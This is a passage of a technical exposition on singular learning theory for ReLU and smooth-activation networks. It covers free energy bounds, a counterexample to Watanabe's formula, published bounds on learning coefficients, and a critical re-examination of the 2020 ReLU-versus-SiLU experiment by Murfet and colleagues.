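Fukumizu proves that M_n still diverges with a single redundant unit, though possibly more slowly. He cites a result of Hayasaka and colleagues that the order is log log n when the network has one step unit and the true function is zero. Rynkiewicz shows that the effect disappears in tanh networks once their weights are bounded. It persists in ReLU networks because their kinks are sharp at any weight, although they need three units to make a bump instead of two.

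Fukumizu's general theorem also makes part of the ReLU estimate rigorous. It states that M_n exceeds every fixed bound, with probability tending to 1, if some sequence of normalized directions out of the truth tends to zero in probability. The bumps provide such a sequence, so M_n is proved to be unbounded in this sense, and only the rate (1/3) log n remains heuristic.

### The λ log n term survives

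M_n can't grow much faster than this. About n^d balls of radius 1/n cover W. At each centre, e^(−nK_n) has mean 1, so −nK_n exceeds t with probability at most e^(−t). Summing these probabilities over the centres shows that the largest value of −nK_n at any centre is at most d log n + O_p(1). On compact sets, a ReLU network's output changes by at most a constant times the change in w, so −nK_n varies by only O_p(1) within a ball, and therefore M_n ≤ d log n + O_p(1).

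Now let β depend on n and set β = 1 − 1/log n. The factor e^((1−β)M_n) is then bounded in probability, while c is about 1/log n. The bound for tempered posteriors becomes I(n/log n), up to a constant factor. So at β = 1,

−log Z_n(1) ≥ λ log n − (λ + m − 1) log log n − O_p(1).

Jensen's inequality gives the upper bound λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O_p(1). The volume law alone therefore determines the free energy of such a network up to a term of order log log n.

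Similar bounds hold for the expected free energy, which gives partial information about prediction. The expected Bayes generalization errors at sample sizes 0 to n − 1 add up to E[F_n] − nS, which is λ log n plus at most a multiple of log log n. This agrees with the λ/n law on average but doesn't prove it at each n.

### A network for which the formula fails

The loss of λ log log n in the lower bound is not just an artefact of the proof. If the slope of the bump is fixed at a = 1 and only its half-width b and centre τ vary, with b uniform on [0, 1/4] and τ uniform on [1/4, 3/4], then K = b³/3 and V(t) = 4(3t)^(1/3) for small t, so λ = 1/3 and m = 1. Watanabe's formula would give a penalty of (1/3) log n + O_p(1).

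Let Z be the contribution to Z_n(1) from parameters with K ≤ log n/(12n). Each likelihood ratio has mean 1, so E[Z] equals the prior probability of these parameters, 4(log n/(4n))^(1/3). For two bumps from this set, the expected product of their likelihood ratios is 1 if they don't overlap and at most about n^(1/6) if they do. The half-widths are at most b_n = (log n/(4n))^(1/3), so two randomly chosen bumps overlap with probability at most 8b_n. The variance of Z is therefore at most about 8b_n · n^(1/6) times (E[Z])².

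That ratio tends to zero, though slowly, so by Chebyshev's inequality Z is close to its mean. This gives an upper bound on the penalty that matches the general lower bound:

−log Z_n(1) = (1/3) log n − (1/3) log log n + O_p(1).

For this counterexample, the formula is off by (1/3) log log n. K is a polynomial on the parameter set, the truth is realizable, the set is compact and the prior is uniform. The only one of Watanabe's conditions that fails is the analyticity of the log likelihood ratio. The counterexample and the lower bound at β = 1 are short calculations that may be unpublished, and no referee has checked them.

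The failure occurs because the prior averages over many independent bumps. At a parameter with nK = s, the factor e^(−nK_n) is typically close to e^(−s) when s is large, apart from fluctuations, but its mean is 1 because it is occasionally huge. In an analytic model, the noise is nearly the same at neighbouring parameters, so integrating over them doesn't average it out. With narrow bumps, the noise differs at each position. Among about n^(1/3) positions, some fit the noise well enough to bring the average over τ back to 1, as long as s is below a small multiple of log n. The integral therefore counts parameters with K up to order log n/n at nearly full weight. Most posterior draws also have K of order log n/n, whereas for β < 1 the order is 1/n.

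The error is small in practice. With a million samples, (1/3) log n is 4.6 and (1/3) log log n is only 0.9, so the log log term would be hard to distinguish from the unknown constant.

The bumps affect the integral only if they make up a substantial share of the near-optimal volume, which the tied weights in the example guarantee. Suppose instead that the three units have independent outgoing weights and that their kinks can lie anywhere in [0, 1]. To form a bump with K < 1/n, the kinks must lie within about n^(−1/3) of each other, and the output's slope and height to the right of the bump must both be within n^(−1/2) of zero. By a rough count, such bumps have prior probability of order n^(−4/3). Parameters with all three kinks within n^(−1/3) of the right end of the input range also have K of order 1/n, but their prior probability is of order n^(−1), so the bumps' share of the volume shrinks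 like n^(−1/3).

In that network, a single well-placed bump still makes the maximum likelihood diverge, but the bumps have a negligible effect on the Bayesian integral. This doesn't prove the full formula for untied networks, where other irregular directions might take up more of the volume.

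## What has been proved about the learning coefficients of ReLU networks?

To apply the free energy bounds to a particular ReLU network, we need its λ, and an upper bound is easier to find than the exact value. By the Jensen bound, if a set of parameters with K below a constant times 1/n has prior probability at least C·n^(−λ), the expected complexity penalty is at most λ log n plus a constant. Nagayasu and Watanabe construct such a set for dense ReLU networks of any depth.

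### Dead units and pass-through layers

In their setting, the truth is a ReLU network with Gaussian noise. The model has at least as many layers as the truth, with at least as many units in each corresponding layer. Any additional layers are at least as wide as the truth's last hidden layer.

In the layers that both networks have, some of the model's units match the true weights and biases to within 1/√n. The redundant units have negative incoming weights and biases. From the second hidden layer on, this makes them always output zero, so their outgoing weights can take any value.

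The additional layers pass the signal on. The weights between the units that carry it form the identity matrix plus small positive numbers, and the biases are positive. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so these layers multiply the signal by an invertible matrix P and add a constant. The output layer undoes this by using the true weights times P⁻¹ and a shifted bias. The range allowed for the small positive numbers doesn't depend on n, so the additional layers don't affect the exponent.

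K is small on this set because ReLU never increases distances, since |max(s, 0) − max(t, 0)| ≤ |s − t|. An error of order 1/√n in the copied weights therefore grows by at most a constant factor per layer, and the model's output differs from the truth by at most c(|x| + 1)/√n. If the inputs have a finite second moment, K is at most a constant times 1/n. Each parameter that must lie within 1/√n of some value contributes a factor of n^(−1/2) to the volume, so λ is at most half the number of such parameters.

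The first hidden layer needs separate treatment because negative weights don't guarantee that its units are dead. In general, the weights leading out of its redundant units must therefore be within 1/√n of zero. Let p\* be the number of parameters of the true network. Let H2 and H2\* be the numbers of units in the first hidden layer of the model and of the truth, and H3\* the number of units in the truth's next layer. The bound is

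λ_ReLU = ½(p\* + H3\*(H2 − H2\*)) for general inputs, and

λ_ReLU = ½p\* for bounded or nonnegative inputs.

Only the second formula equals half the number of parameters of the true network, although the paper's text says the first does. Neither bound grows with the number of layers in the model, and the second doesn't grow with their width either. Nagayasu and Watanabe also bound the expected generalization error by λ_ReLU/n, but only if that error has an asymptotic expansion, which they don't prove.

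### A worked example

A network with 2 inputs, 5 hidden units and 1 output has 21 parameters, so a regular model of this size would have λ = 10.5. If the true network has 3 hidden units, it has 13 parameters, and the model has 2 redundant units. The two formulas then give 7.5 for general inputs and 6.5 for bounded ones.

Both numbers are too high because the construction keeps all 13 copied parameters close to one setting. The rescaling symmetry gives each of the three copied units one direction in which its weights can change without changing the network's function. With bounded inputs, the two dead units add 8 more free parameters, so W0 contains an 11-dimensional surface. K is at most a constant times the squared distance from this surface, so each of the remaining 10 directions adds at most ½ to λ, and λ ≤ 5.

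If the true network's three kink lines are distinct and cross the input range, K grows quadratically in all 10 directions, and the local learning coefficient at these parameters is exactly 5. For a deeper true network without superfluous units, the same argument lowers the bound by ½ for each of its hidden units.

Rescaling lowers the bound from 7.5 to 6 for general inputs, and the bound falls further if the inputs are Gaussian. As in the earlier Gaussian example, a redundant unit with small incoming weights w and a negative bias b is active only in the tails. Its effect on K stays below 1/n as long as |w|² is less than about b²/(2 log n). With two inputs, this condition reduces the volume by a factor of log n rather than a power of n. For two such units, the penalty is at most 5 log n + 2 log log n plus a constant. These refinements are short calculations, and it is unclear whether anyone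 has published them.

### The complete set of optimal parameters

These constructions use only part of W0. Carroll's thesis *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks* (2021) determines all of W0 for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, one output and two inputs that range over the whole plane. It assumes that no smaller network represents the truth and that each unit of the true network has its own kink line, along which the network changes slope. The proof compares the kink lines of the model and the true network, since networks that compute the same function must have the same lines.

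If the model has as many units as the truth, three symmetries generate W0. Two of them are rescaling and the permutation of hidden units. The third, orientation reversal, follows from the identity

max(z, 0) = z + max(−z, 0).

Changing the signs of a unit's incoming weights and bias therefore changes the network's output by a linear function plus a constant. If we do this for several units at once, the linear parts cancel exactly when the sum of q_i w_i over these units is zero, where w_i is the vector of incoming weights and q_i the outgoing weight. We can then adjust the output bias to offset the constant, which leaves the network's function unchanged. For example, with a single input, max(x − 1, 0) + max(−x − 1, 0) is the same function as max(1 − x, 0) + max(1 + x, 0) − 2.

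Orientation reversal adds separate pieces to W0 but doesn't change λ. With m hidden units, each piece has dimension m in a space of 4m + 1 parameters, and K grows quadratically in the other 3m + 1 directions. The local learning coefficient is therefore (3m + 1)/2 on every piece, which is 5 for m = 3.

If the model has more units than the truth, a redundant unit must have zero outgoing weight, zero incoming weights, or the same kink line as one of the true units. Units that share a kink line must together produce the true change of slope. Bounded inputs allow further optimal parameters, such as those with dead units.

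### Exact values from linear networks

*Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2025) gives an exact formula for the learning coefficients of ReLU networks with one hidden layer. (The paper calls them three-layer networks because it counts the input and output layers.) Like the proof of the power law, the method divides the input space into activation regions, on each of which the difference between the model and the truth is affine in x. On a fixed region, the mean squared error lies between two constant multiples of the sum of the squared coefficients of this affine function. The learning coefficient is then that of a linear network, which only multiplies matrices and adds biases.

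Aoyagi removes any unit that outputs zero throughout a neighbourhood of the optimal parameter, divides the remaining units into groups, and adds the linear learning coefficients of the groups. Aoyagi doesn't define the groups explicitly in the theorem, but judging from the proof, each seems to consist of units that are active on the same inputs.

An earlier formula by Aoyagi gives the learning coefficients of linear networks in terms of the layer widths and the rank of the true matrix. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024), in *Geometry of the Fibers of the Multiplication Map*, show that λ for these networks is half the codimension of W0, where the codimension is the number of parameters minus the dimension of W0. For analytic K in general, half the codimension is only an upper bound on λ. They also prove that the codimension doesn't depend on the order of the layer widths when the true matrix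 is zero.

In the worked example, each copied unit forms its own group. The unit's outgoing weight times the vector of its two incoming weights and bias must equal a fixed nonzero vector. This gives three conditions, so each group contributes 3/2. Aoyagi's theorem is for networks without an output bias, and including one adds 1/2. The total for the three groups and the output bias is therefore 3 · 3/2 + 1/2 = 5, which agrees with the direct calculation.

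However, the regions' boundaries move with the parameters. If each true unit has a single counterpart in the model, this doesn't matter, because the moving kink changes K only by a cubic term, which the quadratic term dominates, as in the shifted ReLU example.

The reduction fails when incoming weights are close to zero. Take the unit a·max(wx + b, 0) with inputs uniform on [−1, 1] and a true output of zero. At a = w = b = 0, an arbitrarily small change in w and b can put the kink x = −b/w anywhere inside or outside the input range. Aoyagi's formula treats the unit as the linear function a(wx + b), for which K is comparable to a²(w² + b²) and λ = ½. But the unit outputs zero on every input whenever b < −|w|, which holds on a quarter of the (w, b)-plane in every neighbourhood of the origin, so the local learning coefficient is 0. The rule for removing units doesn't cover this case, because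 the unit is active elsewhere in the same neighbourhood.

It can also fail when two units share a kink. Let the model be

a1·max(x − b1, 0) + a2·max(x − b2, 0),

again with inputs uniform on [−1, 1], and let the truth be max(x, 0). Near a1 = a2 = ½ and b1 = b2 = 0, the linear formula imposes two conditions, a1 + a2 = 1 and a1b1 + a2b2 = 0, which gives λ = 1. Now keep a1 = a2 = ½ and move the kinks apart, to b1 = δ and b2 = −δ. Both conditions still hold, but the network is wrong between the kinks, and K = δ³/24. The distance between the kinks must therefore be at most of order t^(1/3). This adds 1/3 to the exponent, so the local coefficient is 4/3.

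With two inputs, it takes two numbers to specify a kink line, so every redundant unit that shares a kink adds 2/3. In the worked example, the exponent of the near-optimal volume thus depends on the state of the two redundant units:

| Redundant units | Inputs | Local exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Dead | Bounded | 5 |
| Incoming weights near zero, bias negative | Gaussian | 5, with an additional factor of (log 1/t)^(−2) in the volume |
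| Outgoing weight near zero, kink in a place of its own | Bounded or Gaussian | 6 |
| Kink shared with a true unit | Bounded or Gaussian | 19/3 |

Aoyagi's formula also gives 5 for shared kinks, which is wrong. For bounded inputs, this error doesn't affect the global λ, because the parameters with dead units have a smaller exponent. The formula is reliable where each true unit has exactly one active counterpart and all other units are strictly dead, but not at every optimal parameter.

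### Convolutional networks

Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023) extend the construction to image classifiers in *Free energy of Bayesian Convolutional Neural Network with Skip Connection*. Their networks apply several layers of 3 × 3 convolutions with ReLU, average the result over all pixels, and end with dense layers and a softmax, which turns the outputs into class probabilities. They assume that the inputs are bounded and that the truth is a smaller network of the same kind.

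Without skip connections, the bound on λ is half the true network's parameter count, plus ½(9H + 1)H for each additional convolutional layer, where H is the number of channels in the true network's last convolutional layer. With skip connections, which add the input of a block of layers to its output, the bound is half the true network's parameter count, regardless of the model's depth.

The additional layers matter here because the dense layers can't undo a convolution that mixes neighbouring pixels. The bound for networks without skip connections is still higher than it needs to be. The weights at the centre of a filter only mix channels, and the first dense layer can undo this mixing and any positive biases. Only the other 8H² weights have to stay close to zero, so each additional layer should add 4H² to the bound.

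If a block with a skip connection has two or more layers, its inner units can be dead while the skip connection carries the signal, which leaves many of the block's weights free. With only one layer per block, the network adds the convolution's output directly to the signal, so it is less obvious why that layer's weights should be free.

Nagayasu and Watanabe tested the bounds on 4 × 4 images with two classes. The true network has 26 parameters and the models have twice as many filters. The authors used Langevin dynamics, a form of gradient descent with added noise, to sample from the posterior. They report n times the generalization error, averaged over ten runs, with the standard error in brackets:

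| Model | n × error | Bound on λ | Half the number of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No additional layers | 16.0 (1.9) | 13 | 25 |
| One additional layer | 10.0 (0.9) | 32 | 99 |
| Two additional layers | 58.4 (2.3) | 51 | 173 |
| One additional layer, with skip connection | 11.4 (2.3) | 13 | 99 |
| Two additional layers, with skip connections | 15.6 (1.2) | 13 | 173 |

All five errors are well below half the number of parameters, but three exceed the upper bound. For the first model, the discrepancy is larger than it looks because the bound can be lowered from 13 to 10.5. Adding the same amount to both outputs doesn't change the softmax, which makes 3 parameters redundant, and rescaling the two filters makes another 2 redundant. Nagayasu and Watanabe suspect that the sampler hadn't converged, which would explain why the error drops when they add one layer without a skip connection. The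 same problem could have pushed the three errors above the bound. The experiment used only one layer per block, so it doesn't test the case in which dead units explain the result.

### Comparison with analytic networks

Networks with smooth activations generally have neither dead units nor a rescaling symmetry, but they have another source of near-optimal volume. When the incoming weights w of a unit with activation σ are near zero, its output a·σ(w·x) can be expanded in powers of w, and the high-degree terms are tiny even if w is only moderately small.

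Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, turns this into an upper bound on λ for networks with one hidden layer, no biases and an analytic activation with σ(0) = 0. With N inputs and M outputs, each true unit contributes (M + N)/2 to the bound. Kurumadani describes the contribution of R redundant units as a shopping problem. The buyer has a budget of NR, the number of incoming weights of these units, and can buy at most MR items, one for each outgoing weight. The prices are the orders m at which the derivative of σ at zero is nonzero, and at each price m the shop stocks M items for every monomial of degree m in the inputs. The buyer takes the cheapest items first, and the redundant units' contribution to the bound is half the number of items bought, which may be fractional.

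The items have sizes 1, 3, 5 and so on for tanh, and 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on for swish, x/(1 + e^(−x)). In the worked example, which has 2 inputs, 5 units and 1 output, the three true units contribute 4.5. The two redundant units have a total size limit of 4, which is enough for the two items of size 1 that the rule allows. These items add 1, so the bound is 5.5 for both activations.

For a ReLU network without biases, and with inputs in all directions around the origin, the corresponding bound is 11/3. Rescaling reduces each true unit's contribution from 3/2 to 1, which accounts for 1.5 of the difference of about 1.8. Each redundant unit adds 1/3 if it shares a kink, because a kink line through the origin can only rotate.

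The gap can be larger in wide networks. For H tanh units with one input, one output and a true output of zero, the exact coefficient is

λ = (H + k² + k)/(4k + 2), where k is the integer part of √H,

and Kurumadani's bound gives the same value. For H = 100, λ = 5, compared with 100 for a regular model with the same number of parameters.

If the network instead has 100 ReLU units, again without biases, each unit computes a multiple of either max(x, 0) or max(−x, 0). When both kinds are present and the inputs have both signs, a true output of zero imposes one condition on each kind, so the exponent is 1. When all incoming weights have the same sign, there is only one condition, so the exponent is ½, and this smaller value is formally λ. But under a symmetric prior, the weights all have the same sign with probability 2^(−99), so the smaller exponent would dominate only at around 10^60 samples.

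Kurumadani's bound isn't always exact. When the true output is zero and a linear network has n0 inputs, n0 hidden units and n0 outputs, the bound is n0²/2, but the exact value for even n0 is 3n0²/8.

Watanabe (2026), in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning*, studies how λ grows with width. The network has H tanh units without biases, and the true output is again zero. If the incoming weights are random and fixed, the model is regular and λ = HM/2. If the network learns them too, then for sufficiently large H,

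λ ≤ α(N) · H^(N/(N+1)) · M^(1/(N+1)), where α(N) = (N/2)(2/(N − 1)!)^(1/(N+1)).

Learning more parameters can reduce the generalization error. In Watanabe's example of a network with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10,000 hidden units, λ is 500,000 when the incoming weights are fixed and at most 13,737 when they are learned.

The second number doesn't follow from the proof, which uses an approximation that is accurate only when monomials of degree far above N matter. With 100 inputs there are 171,700 monomials of degree 3, so 10,000 units are far too few for the approximation to hold. Evaluating the bound without it gives 170,000. Kurumadani's formula gives the same result. In that formula, 10,000 items counted once and 330,000 counted three times add up to 1,000,000, so 2λ is at most the number of items, 340,000. The proven advantage of learning both layers is therefore a factor of about 3 in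 this example, not 36.

The two bounds for analytic activations do not apply to ReLU, because it has no power series at zero. In the table below, p\* is again the number of parameters of the true network, and every result assumes the truth is realizable.

| Network | Learning coefficient | Further assumptions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense ReLU, any depth | At most ½(p\* + H3\*(H2 − H2\*)) | Inputs with finite second moment | Nagayasu and Watanabe |
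| Dense ReLU, any depth | At most ½p\* | Bounded inputs, or nonnegative ones with finite second moment | Nagayasu and Watanabe |
| Dense ReLU, any depth | At most ½(p\* − number of true hidden units) | Bounded inputs, no superfluous true units | Rescaling argument above |
| ReLU, one hidden layer | Exact, as a sum of linear coefficients | Reliable if each true unit has one active counterpart and all other units are strictly dead | Aoyagi |
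| Convolutional ReLU, no skip connections | At most ½p\* + ½(9H + 1)H per additional layer | Bounded inputs | Nagayasu and Watanabe |
| Convolutional ReLU, skip connections | At most ½p\* | Bounded inputs | Nagayasu and Watanabe |
| Analytic activation, one hidden layer | At most the value from the shopping problem | No biases, bounded inputs, linear independence conditions | Kurumadani |
| Tanh, one wide hidden layer | At most α(N) · H^(N/(N+1)) · M^(1/(N+1)) | No biases, true output zero, H extremely large unless N is small | Watanabe |
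| Linear, any depth | Exactly half the codimension of W0 | No biases | Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi |

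## Does a smooth activation in place of ReLU settle the matter?

Some smooth activation functions are almost indistinguishable from ReLU. Replacing ReLU with one of them makes the network analytic, and Watanabe's theorems then apply if his other conditions hold. But λ describes the limit of infinite data, and even a tiny change to the activation can change that limit.

### Three smooth activations

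The usual smooth replacements for ReLU are softplus, SiLU (sigmoid linear unit, also known as Swish) and GELU (Gaussian error linear unit). Each can take a sharpness parameter τ > 0 and tends to max(z, 0) as τ grows. In the table, Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable.

| Activation | σ_τ(z) | Largest distance from ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Softplus | log(1 + e^(τz))/τ | 0.69/τ |
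| SiLU | z/(1 + e^(−τz)) | 0.28/τ |
| GELU | z·Φ(τz) | 0.17/τ |

All three are analytic on the whole real line. If the inputs are bounded, the log likelihood ratio of a regression network with one of these activations is analytic too.

With Gaussian inputs, an analytic activation doesn't always make K analytic. The power series of softplus and SiLU around zero converge only for |z| < π/τ, because 1 + e^(−τz) is zero at z = ±iπ/τ. For any nonzero w, some Gaussian inputs put wx outside that range, so the power series of K around w = 0 can diverge even though K has derivatives of every order there. GELU avoids this problem because its power series converges everywhere, and fast enough that the expansion of K still converges near w = 0 after averaging over Gaussian inputs.

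*Smoothness Adaptivity in Constant-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) describes a recent return to smooth activations after years of ReLU dominance. Among language models, GPT-2 uses GELU, while the Llama models and DeepSeek-V3 use SiLU in gated units, which multiply the activation by a second weighted sum. These models normally fix τ at 1. DeepSeek-V3 also uses top-k expert routing, so it isn't analytic despite its smooth activation.

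### A limit that depends on the order

Take a single unit a·σ(wx) with one input, uniform on [−1, 1], and let the truth be the unit with a = w = 1. With ReLU, and for positive w,

K(a, w) = (aw − 1)²/12.

The optimal parameters form the curve aw = 1, and λ = 1/2.

A smooth σ breaks the rescaling symmetry. If a·σ(wx) = σ(x) for all x in the input range, the first and second derivatives at x = 0 must agree, so aw = 1 and aw² = 1, which gives a = w = 1. K is a positive definite quadratic form near this point, so λ = 1. A table by Kurumadani gives the same result, since the matrix of second derivatives of K has rank 2 for one true unit with one input and one output.

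So λ is 1 for every finite τ and 1/2 for ReLU. The complexity penalty divided by log n tends to 1 if n goes to infinity before τ, and to 1/2 if τ goes to infinity first.

To see which value a finite data set would show, we can follow K along the old curve. Set w = e^s and a = e^(−s), so that s is the logarithm of the rescaling factor. All three activations satisfy σ_τ(z) = σ_1(τz)/τ, and therefore

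e^(−s) σ_τ(e^s x) = σ_τ′(x), with τ′ = τe^s.

Rescaling a smooth unit is the same as changing its sharpness τ. If τ is already large, this changes the output only for inputs within about 1/τ of zero, where ReLU has its kink.

For small s, the output changes by s·(x·dσ_τ/dx − σ_τ(x)). With SiLU, the expression in brackets is τx²S′(τx), where S(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). Squaring it, averaging over x and substituting u = τx gives

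K ≈ (s²/4τ³) ∫ u⁴ S′(u)² du, with u running from −τ to τ.

As τ grows, the integral tends to 7π⁴/90 − 2π²/3, or about 0.997, so K ≈ 0.249 s²/τ³. One factor of 1/τ comes from the share of inputs near the kink, and the other two come from the squared change in output. The coefficient is 0.38 for softplus and 0.053 for GELU.

A rescaling becomes detectable from the data once nK is of order 1. Setting n times the coefficient of s² equal to 1 gives a crossover at about n = 4τ³ for SiLU, 2.6τ³ for softplus and 19τ³ for GELU. For much smaller n, the unit behaves like a ReLU with λ = 1/2. For much larger n, the penalty is log n − (3/2) log τ plus a constant. At n = τ³, this equals ½ log n plus a constant, so the penalties in the two regimes agree there up to a constant.

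The crossover is gradual because K isn't symmetric in s. For large τ, multiplying w by e gives K ≈ 0.06/τ³, while dividing it by e gives K ≈ 1.2/τ³. K stays below 0.08/τ³ along the curve however large w becomes, because the unit only gets closer to an exact ReLU.

The slope of the penalty against log n is n times the average of K, with each parameter weighted by its prior density times e^(−nK). If the prior is uniform near the curve and w ranges from 1/e to e, this slope is about 0.52 at n = τ³/10, 0.70 at n = 4τ³ and 1.05 at n = 40τ³. So n = 4τ³ is the middle of the transition, and the slope doesn't reach λ = 1 until n is roughly ten times larger.

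### Other directions have other crossovers

Smoothing can also lower λ. One example is the narrow bump for which the free energy formula failed, with slope 1, a free centre and a half-width b between 0 and 1/4. With ReLU, K = b³/3 and λ = 1/3. The bump is a second difference of the activation, so with a smooth activation it is close to b² times the second derivative of σ_τ when b is much smaller than 1/τ.

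*Complexity Measures for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions Using Path-based Norms* (2020) gives the second derivative of SiLU. It equals τ/2 at zero and is concentrated within a few multiples of 1/τ, whereas ReLU's second derivative is an infinitely narrow spike. Squaring and integrating the SiLU derivative gives K ≈ 0.22 τb⁴, so λ = 1/4.

The two expressions for K are equal at b = 1.5/τ, and near-optimal bumps are this narrow when n is about τ³. When n is much larger than τ³, Watanabe's formula holds for the smooth network, and the extra log log n term from the ReLU calculation disappears. When n is smaller than τ³, narrow bumps at different positions still fit nearly independent noise, as they do with ReLU.

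Dead units behave very differently. In the earlier example a·max(x − b, 0), with inputs uniform on [0, 1], truth zero, a between −1 and 1 and b between 0 and 2, the unit is dead for b ≥ 1 and λ = 0. If SiLU replaces ReLU, K is zero only when a = 0, so λ = 1/2. But a SiLU unit whose weighted sum is −d outputs about −d·e^(−τd), so its effect on K shrinks exponentially as τ grows. For large τ, n must reach about 4τe^(2τ) before every unit in this rectangle is detectable, except those with a near 0. This is the n at which nK = 1 for a = 1 and b = 2.

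The table compares this with the crossover for rescaling, again for SiLU.

| τ | K along the old curve, small s | n at crossover, rescaling | n at crossover, dead unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0044 s² | 225 | 28 |
| 10 | 0.00025 s² | 4,000 | 2·10^10 |
| 100 | 2.5·10^(−7) s² | 4,000,000 | 3·10^89 |

At τ = 1, the τ³ law fails because the inputs cover only part of the region where SiLU bends. Using 4τ³ would put the crossover at 4 samples instead of 225. Adjusting a as w changes lowers the coefficient from 0.0044 to 0.0039, which moves the crossover to about 255. A SiLU unit with τ = 1 isn't really dead on this rectangle, since its output at z = −1 is −0.27.

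With τ = 10 and a million samples, the rescaling direction already has its analytic behaviour, while strongly dead units still behave like ReLUs. Neither the ReLU value of λ nor the analytic one would describe a network with both. The near-optimal volume V(t) at t ≈ 1/n still gives the right penalty, up to a constant, but V(t) need not follow a single power of t over the relevant range.

For any fixed architecture with bounded weights and inputs, replacing ReLU with one of these activations changes the output by at most C/τ for some constant C. If both models have the same true parameters, the square roots of their K functions differ by at most √2·C/τ at every parameter. Their near-optimal volumes are therefore close for t well above 1/τ², and the integrals of e^(−nK) are close for n well below τ². The single unit does better than this bound because its output changes on only a small share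 of the inputs.

### The 2020 experiment

Murfet and colleagues compared ReLU and SiLU numerically. Their model has five hidden units, an output bias c and 21 parameters in total. Its two inputs are uniform on the square [−1, 1]². The true network uses m = 3, 4 or 5 units, each with bias −1/3 and outgoing weight 1. The units' incoming weight vectors have length 1 and point in evenly spaced directions.

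For each m, they generated data sets of 1,000 examples and sampled from tempered posteriors with a Hamiltonian Monte Carlo method, which uses gradients to propose distant moves. They chose five inverse temperatures around 1/log 20,000, or about 0.1, and kept 20,000 samples after discarding the first 1,000. Each parameter had a normal prior with standard deviation 50, and the SiLU had τ = 100.

They estimate λ as the slope of a line fitted to the posterior average of nL_n against 1/β. The next table compares the results with the exponents obtained by counting directions in the ReLU network. The m = 3 case is the worked example with three true and two redundant units, for which λ = 5.

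| m | λ by counting, ReLU | Estimate, ReLU (std. dev.) | Estimate, SiLU (std. dev.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 0.526 (0.027) | 0.522 (0.026) |
| 4 | 6.5 | 0.540 (0.025) | 0.539 (0.021) |
| 5 | 8 | 0.555 (0.002) | 0.556 (0.021) |

Murfet and colleagues concluded that the estimates rise with m, as they expected for a more complicated truth, and that the two activations give almost the same values. They also noted that the estimate for m = 5 is far below 8, the value for a K that is quadratic in all directions away from W0, and inferred that K doesn't behave like a quadratic form there. They repeat this inference in the 2022 journal version, where they also say they used three training sets.

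We can check that inference using the matrix of second derivatives of K at an optimal parameter, which contains the averages of products of the output's first derivatives. For m = 5, each hidden unit contributes three independent derivative functions: 1, x1 and x2, each multiplied by an indicator of whether the unit is on. The output bias contributes the constant function.

These 16 functions are linearly independent. Suppose some combination of them is zero on the whole square. Crossing one unit's kink line changes only that unit's terms, so the affine part of those terms must be zero along the line, which makes it a multiple of the unit's weighted sum. A nonzero multiple would still change the slope at the line, so every coefficient must be zero.

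The matrix therefore has rank 16, which confirms the earlier formula (3m + 1)/2 and gives a coefficient of 8. An estimate of 0.555 suggests that the samples weren't near W0. It can't be evidence that K has a different shape there.

A network whose hidden units are all dead would explain the number. On this square, a unit is dead if its bias is below −(|w1| + |w2|), which has probability about 11% under the prior. All five units are dead with probability 1.5·10^(−5). When they are, only c affects the output, and a single parameter with a quadratic loss gives a slope of exactly 1/2. The estimates are 0.02 to 0.06 higher.

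Such a network fits badly, but the high temperature keeps the penalty small. The best constant has K of about 0.07 for m = 5, which is half the variance of the true function. With n = 1,000 and β ≈ 0.1, this misfit multiplies the constant's posterior weight by about e^(−7). Parameters near W0 avoid that factor, but 16 combinations of their weights must take nearly exact values under a prior with standard deviation 50. By a rough estimate, the constant networks have at least a million times as much weight in the tempered posterior as the parameters near W0. This explanation has not been tested on the original samples, but it would also account for the good straight-line fits, because a constant network gives a straight line just as a network near W0 does.

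The agreement between the activations is equally uninformative. With τ = 100, the rescaling crossover for a single unit is at about four million samples, but the experiment used 1,000 and reduced their weight by a further factor of ten. The two networks therefore compute almost the same function for nearly every parameter, so their tempered posteriors should agree whatever their true coefficients are.

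For m = 5, those coefficients differ. A SiLU unit has no rescaling symmetry, so each true unit contributes four independent derivative functions instead of three. With the output bias, this gives rank 21 and λ = 10.5, compared with λ = 8 for ReLU. The experiment gave 0.556 and 0.555.

The rise with m is weak evidence too. The estimates increase by less than 0.02 from one m to the next, which is smaller than all but one of the standard deviations, while counting predicts increases of 1.5. A more informative test would use a narrower prior, start the sampler at a known optimal parameter and use values of n on both sides of the crossover.

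### Is the kink unimportant?

Murfet and colleagues argue that SiLU's competitive results on standard benchmarks show that ReLU's lack of analyticity is "probably not fundamental". This is reasonable as a claim about performance, since a network evidently doesn't need kinks to learn well. The small distance between the activations also supports the claim that a ReLU network and a sufficiently sharp smooth one have nearly the same free energy at moderate n, but neither argument shows that the two networks have the same λ.

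One objection is that smoothing removes the rescaling symmetry, which is a large part of what makes ReLU networks singular. The crossover calculation shows that the symmetry still holds for practical purposes when n is well below τ³, so the analytic λ gives too large a penalty there. At larger n, the data are sufficient to distinguish rescaled parameters, so counting the symmetry gives too small a penalty.

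Real models keep τ at 1, so the sharpness comes from the weights and inputs. A unit whose weighted sum ranges over ±10 bends as sharply, relative to its input range, as the earlier example with τ = 10. The crossover also depends on the size of the unit's contribution to the output. If that contribution is 100 times smaller, K is 10,000 times smaller and the crossover needs 10,000 times as many samples. Large models are trained on enough data to resolve the rescaling of many units, but probably not all.

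Some rescaling symmetries don't depend on ReLU's kink. A gated unit computes a·σ(w·x)·(v·x), and multiplying v by c while dividing a by c leaves this output unchanged for any σ. The gated SiLU units in Llama therefore have an exact rescaling symmetry even though they are analytic. All three smooth activations also satisfy σ(z) = z + σ(−z), the identity that makes orientation reversal possible in ReLU networks.

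The kink in ReLU can affect training as well as λ. *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations* (2026) compares GELU and ReLU networks with small initial weights. With GELU, most singular values of the first layer's initial gradient shrink in proportion to the initialization scale, but with ReLU they don't depend on it. A smooth unit is nearly linear when its weighted sum is close to zero, whereas a ReLU has the same kink at every scale. The two activations therefore become less alike as the weights get smaller and more alike as they get larger.

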